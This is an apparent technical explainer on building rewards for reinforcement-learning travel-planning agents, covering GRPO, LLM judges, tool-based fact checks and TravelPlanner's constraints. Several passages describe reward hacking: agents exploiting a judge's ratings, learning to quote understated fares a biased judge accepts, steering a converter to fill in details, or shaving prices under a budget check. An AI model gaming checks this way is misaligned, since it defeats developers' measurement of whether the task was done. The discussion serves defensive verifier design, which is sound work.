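# Checking prices, times and locations with tools when computing rewards for planning agents

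## Planning agents and where their rewards come from

A planning agent is a language model that calls tools over several steps and then delivers a plan, such as a travel itinerary, a shopping basket or a schedule of meetings. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. A travel plan is bad if its flight does not exist or its hotel costs twice the stated price, so the reward depends on such facts. Some training systems use a second language model to judge them. Others use a program that looks them up through a structured API and computes the reward from the results. A structured API is a service that takes typed arguments, such as a city and a date, and returns typed fields, such as a fare or a closing time.

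*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one traveller who wants to leave Gulfport for three days in Charlotte, from 5 to 7 March 2022, on a budget of 1,800 dollars. The agent writes a line or two of reasoning, then makes a tool call, in this case a flight search with the two cities and the date. The software runs the search and adds the list of flights to the text the model reads. The agent reasons again, searches for rooms in Charlotte, then for restaurants, and so on until it writes the itinerary, which lists each day's city, flight number and times, meals, sights and lodging.

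A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, including its tool calls and final plan. Rollouts are long. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,198 successful rollouts for tasks like the Charlotte trip. These averaged 9.2 tool calls and about 10,300 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

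### How a reward changes the model

The simplest way to train such an agent is to show it good rollouts and have it copy them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Planner-R1* that a model trained this way is brittle when the tasks shift or the examples are poor. Reinforcement learning needs no example rollouts, only a way to score the agent's output. In their setup, every token the agent emits counts as an action, and the agent receives a single score when it finishes the plan.

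Most of the work on planning agents turns scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It runs the agent several times on the same task and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* is

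$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward. Suppose the agent plans the Charlotte trip eight times, and two of the plans are valid and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each valid plan gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each invalid one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two valid rollouts more likely and every token of the other six less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can move the model. "Every token" is meant literally: a rollout with eight sensible searches and one wrong fare in the final plan gets −0.58 throughout, searches included.

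Because advantages are relative to the group, one wrong reward changes the advantage of every plan in it. If the scorer wrongly passes one of the six bad plans, the mean reward rises to 0.375, that plan's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantages of the two valid plans fall from 1.73 to 1.29.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, there is nothing to compare. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyze this for rewards of 0 or 1. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. They prove that it sets the size of the update, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning that all attempts succeed or all fail. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* produces a unanimous group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a large collection of mathematics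 problems, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. Among other changes to GRPO, the well-known variant Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and another, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more.

### Rewards that a program can compute

GRPO's formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. For years the usual source was a reward model, a network trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the alternative, in which a verification function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

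Mathematics and programming are well suited to rewards based on automatic checks. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, so that a rule could find it and check it against the known answer. For competition programming, it ran the submitted code against test cases. With these rewards and no worked examples, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a check that uses symbolic algebra instead of string matching, so that it accepts equivalent ways of writing an expression.

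DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this stage because its researchers had observed that they are open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a higher reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. In a later stage, they used reward models for helpfulness, where no rule was available, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to hacking there too.

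Programs that compute rewards can also get them wrong. In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for trusting such a program: it must run correctly, its acceptance rule must capture the task, and the model being trained must be unable to tamper with it. They still consider learned evaluators useful for qualities that are hard to express as executable checks.

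A travel plan seems hard to score because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Thousands of itineraries would satisfy the traveller from Gulfport, and two good ones may have no hotel, restaurant or flight in common. In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe travel planning as open-ended and "without explicit ground truth", unlike mathematics.

A travel plan has no single correct answer, but most of its parts can be checked. A program can look up the flight number in the airline's schedule, the room's nightly price and the restaurant's address, and test whether the total cost exceeds 1,800 dollars. Programming is similar, since many different programs can pass the same tests and nobody compares them with a model solution. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) takes this approach to plans for groups of travellers. A plan is valid only if it passes nine deterministic checks,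 including that every night has exactly one hotel booking, that each visit falls within opening hours and that no one is in two activities at once. The checks don't measure whether the trip is any good, which is much harder to do with a program.

### Three sources for one fact

Suppose the agent's plan for Charlotte lists the return flight at $140, but the airline charges $215. Whether the reward reflects the error depends on where the scoring system gets the fare.

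**A language model's memory.** The system gives only the plan to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or accept another model's output. The judge can rely only on what it learned in training. It may rate 140 dollars as plausible for a flight of that length, and the reward then measures only plausibility.

**Tool records read by a language model.** A tool record is the data a tool returned, saved for comparison with the plan. Here the judge sees the flight search result, including the 215, next to the plan. Ning and colleagues built their reward this way at the ride-hailing company DiDi. They prompt DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether the itinerary is feasible in time and space. If it is, the model then checks, turn by turn, whether the itinerary accurately reflects each tool response. The reward is 1 only if every turn passes. In *ArenaFlow* (2026), the judge receives two agents' complete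 tool-call logs and final answers, scores them and picks a winner.

A program compares the 140 in the plan with the 215 in the tool record and finds that they differ. Zhu and colleagues make this easy by requiring the agent to write its plan in a fixed format with typed fields. Each transport entry, for example, must include a mode, origin, destination and duration. A plan that breaks the format receives no reward.

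Experiments on judges that grade answers to factual questions suggest that the second arrangement is not equivalent to the third, even though the judge is given the correct fare in both. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answer with a different one and told the judges to grade against it, which they often failed to do. The failure almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge already had in memory, so the judges had understood the instructions but were relying on memory instead of the reference. *Task Matters* (2025) reports a milder version of this in ordinary grading. Agreement between GPT-4o and a human grader, corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans, and some of the disagreements were cases where the model had relied on its own knowledge over the answer supplied. The newer GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline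 when memory and text conflicted, so using a stronger judge would not necessarily fix the problem.

Neither experiment used travel plans, and the effect may well be smaller for them. A model is unlikely to have a strong prior about the fare on a particular Saturday. It is more likely to have one about the opening hours of a famous museum, and if that prior is outdated, it could override a fresh record.

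The same system can use both arrangements. *HyperMCTS* (2026), which uses rewards to steer a search among candidate plans rather than to train a model, has code check travel plans against a local database but gives shopping plans to a judge along with the stored product attributes and coupons. The code-based arrangement often still uses a language model for a minor step. In *HyperMCTS*, a small language model copies what the written itinerary states into fields, which the code then checks against the database.

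In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) at the booking company Trip.com describe an evaluator that includes some ratings from a language model, for example on whether a route takes in a city's iconic landmarks. During reinforcement learning, they turned those ratings off and scored rollouts by rules alone, because they expected the agent to learn to exploit the language model's ratings.

### TravelPlanner

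Much of this work builds on *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in February 2024. Its 1,225 requests, 1,000 of which form the test set, are for trips of three, five or seven days to one, two or three cities. The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and a notebook for storing what it finds. The tools search a fixed database of nearly four million records, which serves as a sandbox, a stable copy of tools and data. About 3.8 million of the records are flights, 9,552 are restaurants and 5,064 are places to stay.

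Much of the data comes from real sources but was deliberately altered. The flights come from a public dataset for March 2022, but Xie and colleagues generated each fare by multiplying the distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. They took restaurants from a public listing and assigned them to cities at random, so one sample plan lists breakfast at "Nagaland's Kitchen, Charlotte". A judge working from memory could not check these details, because the correct fare is the one in the database.

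A script drew the cities, dates and constraints for each request and stored them as fields, and GPT-4 then turned the fields into a sentence. The scoring code therefore has the traveller's budget and room type as data and never needs to interpret the request. Twenty graduate students wrote a working plan for each request to make sure that at least one existed, and the researchers reset each budget to fit what that plan cost. GPT-4-Turbo extracts the transport, meals, sights and lodging from the agent's text, and scripts test them against thirteen constraints rather than comparing them with the students' plan. Eight are commonsense constraints, which any workable plan must meet even if the traveller doesn't mention them, and five are hard constraints, which the traveller states. The table lists the constraints with GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates on roughly the hardest third of the test requests,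 where it had to gather its own information.

| Constraint | Kind | What the plan must do | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | Commonsense | Use only items that are in the database | 33.9 |
| Complete information | Commonsense | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's lodging | 58.0 |
| Within current city | Commonsense | Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 68.3 |
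| Reasonable city route | Commonsense | Change cities in a sensible order | 54.9 |
| Diverse restaurants | Commonsense | Repeat no restaurant | 86.8 |
| Diverse attractions | Commonsense | Repeat no attraction | 94.0 |
| Non-conflicting transport | Commonsense | Avoid combinations such as flying and driving one's own car | 83.1 |
| Minimum nights | Commonsense | Respect each lodging's minimum stay | 51.1 |
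| Budget | Hard | Stay within the total | 4.4 |
| Room rule | Hard | Allow for pets, smoking, children, parties or visitors as asked | 11.3 |
| Cuisine | Hard | Include the cuisines requested | 11.4 |
| Room type | Hard | Match the type requested | 13.8 |
| Transport | Hard | Obey "no flight" or "no self-driving" | 18.6 |

The main measure is the final pass rate, the share of tasks whose plan satisfies every constraint. GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.6% on the test set, and the four other models in the same setting reached zero. GPT-4-Turbo met 63.3% of the commonsense constraints when they were counted individually, but only 2.0% of its plans met all eight. If each of the eight checks passed independently 63.3% of the time, all eight would pass about 2.6% of the time, so the 2.0% rate is roughly what its errors on individual constraints would produce.

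The agents failed partly because they searched poorly. The students' three-day plans used two flight searches, one each way, while GPT-4-Turbo saved an average of 0.7 flight searches to its notebook. Agents also searched with the wrong year, got no results and repeated the search. But when Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the necessary information and asked only for the plan, only 4.4% of its plans passed. Some of those plans gave the outbound and return flights the same number. The sandbox check catches this error, which a casual reader could easily miss.

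Xie and colleagues encouraged others to use the scripts' feedback for reinforcement learning on the training requests. With a pass rate of 0.6%, this is hard to do if only a perfect plan earns a reward. If all tasks were equally hard, about 95% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and by Bay and Yearick's result the agent would learn nothing from those groups. Later teams found ways around this, and the models they trained on the benchmark's checks now score far above general-purpose models such as Kimi-K2.5, which Wu and colleagues report scoring below 15%.

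## How guessed facts distort a reward

Suppose the Charlotte itinerary lists a return flight at 140 dollars, a museum visit that ends at 5.45 pm and a 25-minute drive to dinner. An LLM judge without tools must use only the itinerary's text to decide whether each of these details is right.

The fare is the hardest to guess. Fares change from day to day, so at best the judge knows what such a flight usually costs. TravelPlanner's fares are partly random, so a flight with a distance of 600 can cost anything from 120 to 300 dollars. A judge that knew this range could reject a fare of 40 dollars, but it couldn't tell that 215 dollars is the true fare and 140 is false. The museum's closing time is easier, though the judge may have learned an outdated time or not know about the shorter Sunday hours. The judge can estimate the drive time from what it has learned about the city's geography. It could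 then reject a plan that allows ten minutes for a two-hour drive, but it couldn't determine whether 25 minutes is enough at rush hour.

The judge returns a score in all three cases. Unless the prompt offers a "cannot tell" option, the training software cannot distinguish a verdict based on knowledge from a guess.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test. The model gets no tools or documents, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect, while an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If a model gives *p*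 partially correct answers and *i* incorrect ones, and declines *a* questions, its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right.

When GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort lacks the answer to a question, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering in part, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. This rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that the model gets most facts wrong. Only one other model answered more questions correctly. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

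Argon's 4% reflects how often it declines to answer. It got about 48% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 52%, which is about 2% of all questions. On roughly half of the test, it declined or gave a partial answer. A scoring system could use such a model well by accepting "I don't know" as a verdict and then looking the fact up. If the prompt requires a number for every plan, this advantage disappears.

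The rates also depend on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for the same model on an older set of 6,000 questions. The firm has since switched to a revised set of 3,000, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two. On the older set, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a judge's tendency to guess can change a lot from one model to the next.

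None of this measures judges of travel plans directly. The questions come from fields such as law, health and engineering, and they require the model to recall a value, whereas a judge has to confirm a value it is given. Confirming may be easier, but few judge prompts state that declining to answer is better than being wrong.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

Two of the eight Charlotte plans are valid. If the judge accepts 20% of invalid plans and rejects 10% of valid ones, it accepts on average 1.8 of the two valid plans and 1.2 of the six invalid ones. It therefore rewards three plans on average, and 40% of the reward goes to invalid plans.

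These error rates are not extreme. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined two established LLM judges for web-browsing agents. One accepted at least 45% of failed runs and the other at least 22%. They also cite a benchmark on which no LLM judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. Those judges had screenshots of the agent's actions, and so had more evidence than a judge working from memory.

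The same judge distorts the reward more when the agent is weaker. On TravelPlanner, only six in a thousand of GPT-4-Turbo's plans are valid. The judge would accept 5.4 of those six on average, along with 199 of the 994 invalid ones, so about 97% of the plans it rewarded would be invalid.

The judge's errors also produce updates where there should be none. Under an exact check, a group of eight invalid plans produces no update. The judge accepts at least one of the eight with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If it accepts exactly one, that plan gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO. In a group with exactly two valid plans, all scored correctly, each valid plan gets 1.73, so the invalid plan is reinforced more strongly than a valid one would be. Late in training, when all eight plans may be valid, the judge rejects at least one 57% of the time, and the update then makes a valid plan less likely.

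A judge can instead assess the plan fact by fact and accept it only if every fact passes. This requires very high accuracy on each one. A three-day itinerary easily contains twenty facts, given two flights with their numbers, times and fares, the lodging and nine meals. If the judge is right about each fact 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a fully valid plan passes with probability

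$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

To pass 95% of valid plans with 20 facts each, the judge would need to be right about each fact 99.7% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. At 97% accuracy per fact, up to 97% of valid plans could pass if the errors all fell in the same few plans, but only 40% would if no plan had more than one error.

This judge is at least strict, since it passes a plan with one wrong fact only 1.7% of the time. A judge that relies on plausibility is likely to be too lenient, because true facts usually look plausible but so do many false ones. If it accepts 99.5% of true facts and half of the false ones, it passes 90% of valid plans, 45% of plans with one wrong fact and 23% of plans with two. For plans with two wrong facts, its pass rate is close to that of the judge in the first example.

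### Random and systematic errors

How much harm these errors do depends on whether the agent can influence them. Suppose they are random, so that the judge accepts any valid plan with probability 0.9 and any invalid plan with probability 0.2. The average rewards for valid and invalid plans then differ by 0.7 instead of 1. Training needs more rollouts to average out the noise, but it still moves the agent in the right direction as long as the judge accepts valid plans more often than invalid ones.

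Now suppose the judge's errors are not random. It accepts every plan whose only fault is an understated price and rejects all other invalid plans. If plans with only this fault make up one in five invalid plans in a fixed test set, this judge and the random one would both accept 20% of invalid plans. During training, however, every plan with only this fault earns the full reward, so the agent writes more of them. Once they make up half of the invalid plans, the judge accepts 50% of invalid plans, although the judge has not changed. Developers would therefore learn little about the final error rate by measuring it before training.

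A judge could acquire this bias because many of the prices in its training data are several years old and lower than today's. It would then find the false fare of 140 dollars more believable than the true fare of 215. If it accepted otherwise identical plans 80% of the time with the false fare and 50% of the time with the true one, quoting the correct fare would lower the agent's expected reward by 0.3. The low fare would also make it easier to stay under the traveller's 1,800-dollar budget. GRPO makes whatever the judge accepted more likely, so the agent would learn to quote low fares even without any information about the judge's bias. More rollouts would not help, because they average out random errors but would show the higher reward for low fares more consistently.

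The same distinction limits how much developers gain by asking the judge several times. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) note that averaging *K* independent scores divides the variance by *K* but leaves the bias unchanged. In their experiments, additional scores helped less as *K* grew, which they attribute to biases that the repeated scores share on harder examples.

### The case for judges without tools

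Even so, there are good reasons to use a plain LLM judge. It needs only a prompt, while TravelPlanner needed a large database and scripts that work only for travel. Kwok and colleagues applied one method to software tasks, robot videos and simulated medical records without training a model for any of them. They chose the medical tasks partly because exact checkers for them are expensive to build.

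Their method also shows how much room for improvement an ordinary judge leaves. When a language model writes a score, it first assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual judge keeps only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues take the weighted average instead. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5 gives 4.4 rather than 4. They repeat this *K* times for each of several criteria, and the reward is the mean of all the results:

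$$R = \operatorname{mean}_{c,k}\Big(\sum_{g} p_g\, x_g\Big)$$

Here *c* is the criterion, *k* is the repetition, *p_g* is the probability the judge gives to level *g* of the scale in that repetition, and *x_g* is that level's numerical value.

They tested this on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, where one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to give the successful attempt the higher score. Each change helped by a few points:

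| Change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scale, from 1 to 20 levels | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Repeated scoring, from 1 to 16 times | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2 to 76.4 | 78.3 |

Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. In one example, a judge with a five-point scale tied the two attempts in 88 of 100 runs and ranked the right one higher in the other 12. With weighted averages on a 20-point scale, it ranked the right attempt higher in 77 runs and the wrong one in 23. That signal is better overall, but a wrong ranking trains the agent toward the wrong attempt, whereas an ordinary tie just gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

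Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as rewards. A robot policy reached the same success rates with about 1.8 times fewer steps, and a model learning mathematics needed about 10% fewer. In both cases, they added the judge's score as partial credit to an existing reward for actual success.

A carefully designed judge can do better than these averages suggest. Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web agents that accepts almost no failed runs and agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other. It writes its criteria before it receives the run, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. They credit the combination of design choices, but their judge also runs on a newer model, GPT-5.2, while the two older judges use GPT-4o and o4-mini.

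In all of these experiments, the judge's input included much of the evidence it needed, as terminal output, video or screenshots. Kwok and colleagues observe that a finer scale gives the judge no new information about the attempt. Asking it sixteen times doesn't either, so if the fare is missing from the judge's input, averaging sixteen guesses only makes the result less variable.

### Giving the judge tools

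An obvious remedy is to let the judge look things up. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, made an early attempt with Themis, a reward model that can call seven tools, including a calendar, a weather service, a translator and Google search. Themis first decides whether to call a tool, then uses any result to write out its reasoning and produce a score. Li and colleagues compared it with a reward model built on the same language model, Vicuna-7B, but without tools. Both had to score the better of two answers higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

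| Questions that call for | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100 |
| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| All test questions | 75.6 | 93.3 |

Without tools, the reward model was 33.7% accurate on translation, meaning it scored the worse translation higher about two times in three. Random errors would only bring accuracy down towards 50%, so the error was systematic, and a model trained on these scores would have learned to translate badly.

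Unlike the other model, Themis both used tools and learned from written reasoning. The reasoning explains little of the gain, since a version of Themis trained without it still reached 89.3%.

Google search is the exception, and a later system had a similar problem with it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RewardAgent, which adds two kinds of checks to a conventional reward model. To check stated constraints such as a length limit, a language model writes a short Python script and the system runs it. To check facts, a language model finds the claims on which two answers differ, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and scores both answers. The evidence can come from the model's own memory or from Google, so Peng and colleagues could switch the source of the facts and keep the rest of the system the same.

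Switching from memory to Google slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 72.5% to 70.3% with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model and from 63.2% to 62.5% with the smaller Llama3-8B. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material. Fact-checking from memory still helped. Without it, accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of paired chat answers, fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. The Python scripts also helped, raising accuracy on a test of stated constraints from 60.4% to 75.5%.

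This does favour judges that rely on memory, but it probably doesn't apply to fares. A language model may well have memorised the answer to a general-knowledge question, in which case search results can only make its answer worse, but it can't have memorised what an airline charges on a particular Saturday. The form of the evidence probably matters too. A calendar or weather tool returns the value itself, whereas a search engine returns text in which the judge still has to find it. In Themis, calendar and weather tools brought accuracy to 100% and search reduced it, although the questions also differed. All the models in these two experiments are weak by current standards, and a newer one would likely make better use of search results.

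Neither experiment trained a planning agent, so neither measures how much a planner gains from a reward based on looked-up facts. A clean test would be to train the same agent in two separate runs on the same tasks and constraints, with a judge that uses its memory in one run and the database in the other. TravelPlanner would be convenient for this but would exaggerate the benefit of lookups, because its altered data make the judge's memory almost useless. If the fares and addresses were real, the judge might sometimes remember them correctly.

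## From a written plan to a verdict on each fact

The verification layer is the software that checks a plan against a database. It first turns the agent's text into separate facts, such as a fare or a closing time. For each fact, it then runs a programmatic check, which is code that compares the fact with a record and returns a verdict.

There are five steps: parse the plan into typed fields, match each name to a record, query the tool for the value, compare the value with the plan, and return one of three verdicts. In outline:

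```
def check(fact, source):
    if fact.has_missing_fields():
        return FAIL
    matches = source.find(fact.name, fact.city, fact.type)
    if matches is NO_ANSWER:
        return COULD_NOT_CHECK
    if len(matches) == 0:
        return FAIL if source.is_complete else COULD_NOT_CHECK
    if len(matches) > 1:
        return COULD_NOT_CHECK
    record = source.query(matches[0], fact.date, fact.party_size)
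    if record is NO_ANSWER or record.lacks(fact.field):
        return COULD_NOT_CHECK
    return PASS if rule(fact, record) else FAIL

verdicts = [check(fact, source) for fact in parse(plan)]
```

Checks that involve several facts, such as the total cost or two overlapping activities, run on the whole plan afterwards. Only the last line of the function compares anything, and the rest deals with missing information, where mistakes can distort the reward as much as a wrong price.

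### When the checker cannot tell

Suppose again that two of eight Charlotte plans are valid, and that the fare service times out on one of the valid ones. If the software scores the timeout as a failure, that plan's advantage under GRPO is −0.38 instead of 1.73, so training makes a valid plan less likely. If one lookup in a hundred gets no answer and a plan needs twenty lookups, 18% of plans have at least one unanswered lookup.

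Gaps in the data do more harm than timeouts because they are systematic. A map service is more likely to lack opening hours for a small museum than for a famous one. If missing hours count against the plan, the agent gets a higher reward for sending everyone to the famous museum, and it will learn to do so.

Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem (2025), in *Iti-Validator*, check itineraries against flight durations from an aviation API. They retry a failed query up to three times, then validate only with the durations they have. *HyperMCTS* handles missing data less carefully. It leaves out checks with no defined result, but gives a plan zero if the task's database is missing or the checker crashes. If the software calls the checker without a database at all, any plan that parses into days gets 0.3, more than a plan that was checked and earned 0.2. *HyperMCTS* only searches among candidate plans,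 so a false zero loses it one candidate, but the same zero in training would change the model.

Sometimes the missing information is in the plan rather than the source. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a travel benchmark with an invented database, counts a visit with no start time as a violation. Otherwise an agent could avoid the opening-hours check by leaving out the times.

A name with no matching record is harder to judge. In one TREK task, Amazon's Nova Pro scheduled a visit to Hagia Sophia in Istanbul. The building exists, but it isn't in TREK's database, so the plan failed. That is fair in TREK because the prompt defines the database as the whole world and limits agents to what the tools return. With a live map service, a restaurant may be missing because it opened last month, so the right verdict is "could not check".

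How much an unchecked fact should count depends on how the reward combines the verdicts. If the reward ignores such facts, the agent may learn to choose places that nobody can check. Developers can watch for this by tracking the share of "could not check" verdicts during training.

### Strict formats and language-model converters

A plan is easiest to parse if the agent writes it as data, as Zhu and colleagues require. Their format is JSON, a standard way of writing data as text, with one object for each day. The city field holds either one city or a pair labelled "from" and "to", and the transport cost is per person for a flight but per vehicle for a taxi. *GroupTravelBench* also specifies how to write dates and 24-hour times, and it requires a transport entry whenever the group changes city.

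Code can read such a plan without interpreting it, but it also penalizes slips that a traveller would not notice. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) describes one case in TravelPlanner's scripts, which build a list of cities from each day's "current city" field and require the list to begin and end with the traveller's home city. The home city is added to the list only if the agent writes "from Gulfport to Charlotte" on the day of travel. An agent that writes just "Charlotte" for the first day fails the route check even if it booked the right flight.

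Some systems let the model fix such errors. *ROAM* (2026), which generates itineraries, recovers the longest valid piece of JSON from the start of the output. It then checks the fields, the number of days and the order of the times, and sends the model a list of specific errors to repair. The day count matters because a five-day plan that breaks off after the third day can look like a valid three-day plan. In training, the repair should be part of the rollout, or the agent will receive credit for a plan it did not write.

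The alternative is to let the agent write text and have a second language model convert it, as TravelPlanner does. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, uses Qwen-Plus-2507 to turn itineraries into structured fields. Code then checks 21 points, including opening hours, transfer times and budget arithmetic. The agent's output stays readable, and a good plan doesn't fail because of a misplaced bracket.

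Conversion errors carry over into a reward that code otherwise computes exactly. A two-day sample itinerary in DeepPlanning has 28 lines, each with a start time, an end time, an activity type and a description, so a converter must copy at least 112 values. If it copies each value correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, 11% of such itineraries will contain at least one error.

These errors can make a valid plan fail, as when the converter reads dinner at 18:00 as 8:00. They can also make an invalid plan pass, as when the converter completes a partial name or fills in a missing time. The second kind is more worrying in training because the agent can learn to write in ways that lead the converter to make such additions. Code can catch many errors of both kinds by testing whether each extracted name and number appears in the agent's text. If one doesn't, the verdict should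 be "could not check", and the software can run the conversion again.

DeepPlanning's prompt requires a fixed layout for each line, so ordinary code could probably parse most of the plan. TREK avoids conversion by having the agent submit its plan through a tool call, as an object with named fields. This hurts weak models. Two of the three lowest-ranked models in TREK rank there because of malformed plans and tasks on which they never submitted a plan.

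### Matching names to records

DeepPlanning tells agents to copy names exactly as the tools return them, so "Temple of Heaven" does not count as "Temple of Heaven Park". *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) has a similar prompt for TravelPlanner that asks for "Name, City" with the name copied verbatim. The agent can always follow this rule, pedantic as it looks, because the full name is in its search results.

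Looser matching by string similarity is risky. It would score "Hilton Charlotte Airport" and "Hilton Charlotte Uptown" as nearly the same, although they are different hotels, and "The Met" and "Metropolitan Museum of Art" as unrelated, although they are the same place. A list of known aliases handles both cases better. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel conversations, has an index of canonical names with the address, coordinates, city and type of each place.

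The city has to match as well as the name. TREK requires both but ignores capitalization, and for a flight it compares the flight number, the two cities and the schedule. TravelPlanner's scripts check whether the name of the day's city appears anywhere in an entry's text, so a restaurant in Charlottesville, Virginia, passes as one in Charlotte, North Carolina.

Even a name and city together may match several records, such as two branches of a restaurant chain. DeepPlanning's records include the branch in the name. The cleanest solution is to have the agent copy the record's identifier, as DeepPlanning does for products in its shopping tasks. If the format has a field for the identifier and the agent leaves it empty, the ambiguity is the agent's fault and the check can return a fail.

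### Prices

A price check has to bring both prices to the same unit. If *b* is the recorded price before tax, τ the tax rate, *f* any fixed fees and *x* the exchange rate, the price to compare is

$$p = \big(b\,(1+\tau) + f\big)\,x$$

If the record already includes tax, τ and *f* are zero. Hotels in the United States often quote rates before tax, so a checker that compares a pre-tax rate with a plan's full price would reject correctly priced plans. The exchange rate should be the one from the day of the quote, saved with the record.

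The price also depends on the date of the quotation. A fare for 5 March may be 140 dollars if the agent searches in January and 215 dollars in late February. A fair check compares the price in the plan with the fare the agent could see when it wrote the plan, so the verification layer needs to save the time of each lookup as well as the travel date.

The total is then the sum of each price times the number of units:

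$$C = \sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Most mistakes happen in *q*. The DeepPlanning sample itinerary takes three people from Hefei to Nanjing and back, with one night in a hotel:

| Item | Recorded price (yuan) | Multiply by | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 67 per person, each way | 3 people × 2 journeys | 402 |
| Hotel | 441 per room and night | 2 rooms × 1 night | 882 |
| Three meals | 99, 294 and 53 per person | 3 people | 1,338 |
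| City wall | 30 per person | 3 people | 90 |
| Seven taxi rides | 211 in all, per vehicle | 1 vehicle | 211 |
| Total | | | 2,923 |

A checker that charged the taxis per person would add 422 yuan and might fail a plan that is within budget. The number of rooms is the number of guests divided by the room's capacity, rounded up. The number of nights is one less than the number of days if the travellers leave on the last day.

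Prices need some tolerance, because agents round. A typical rule accepts a stated price *s* if

$$|s - p| \le \max(a,\; r\,p)$$

with, say, *a* at one dollar and *r* at 2%. The tolerance should apply only to individual prices. If the checker adds up the stated prices to test the budget, an agent can shave a little off each one and slip under the limit. The checker should instead add up the recorded prices, as TREK does. Qi and colleagues ignore the prices in the plan altogether for this reason: agents may round them legitimately, and the budget check charges the recorded price anyway.

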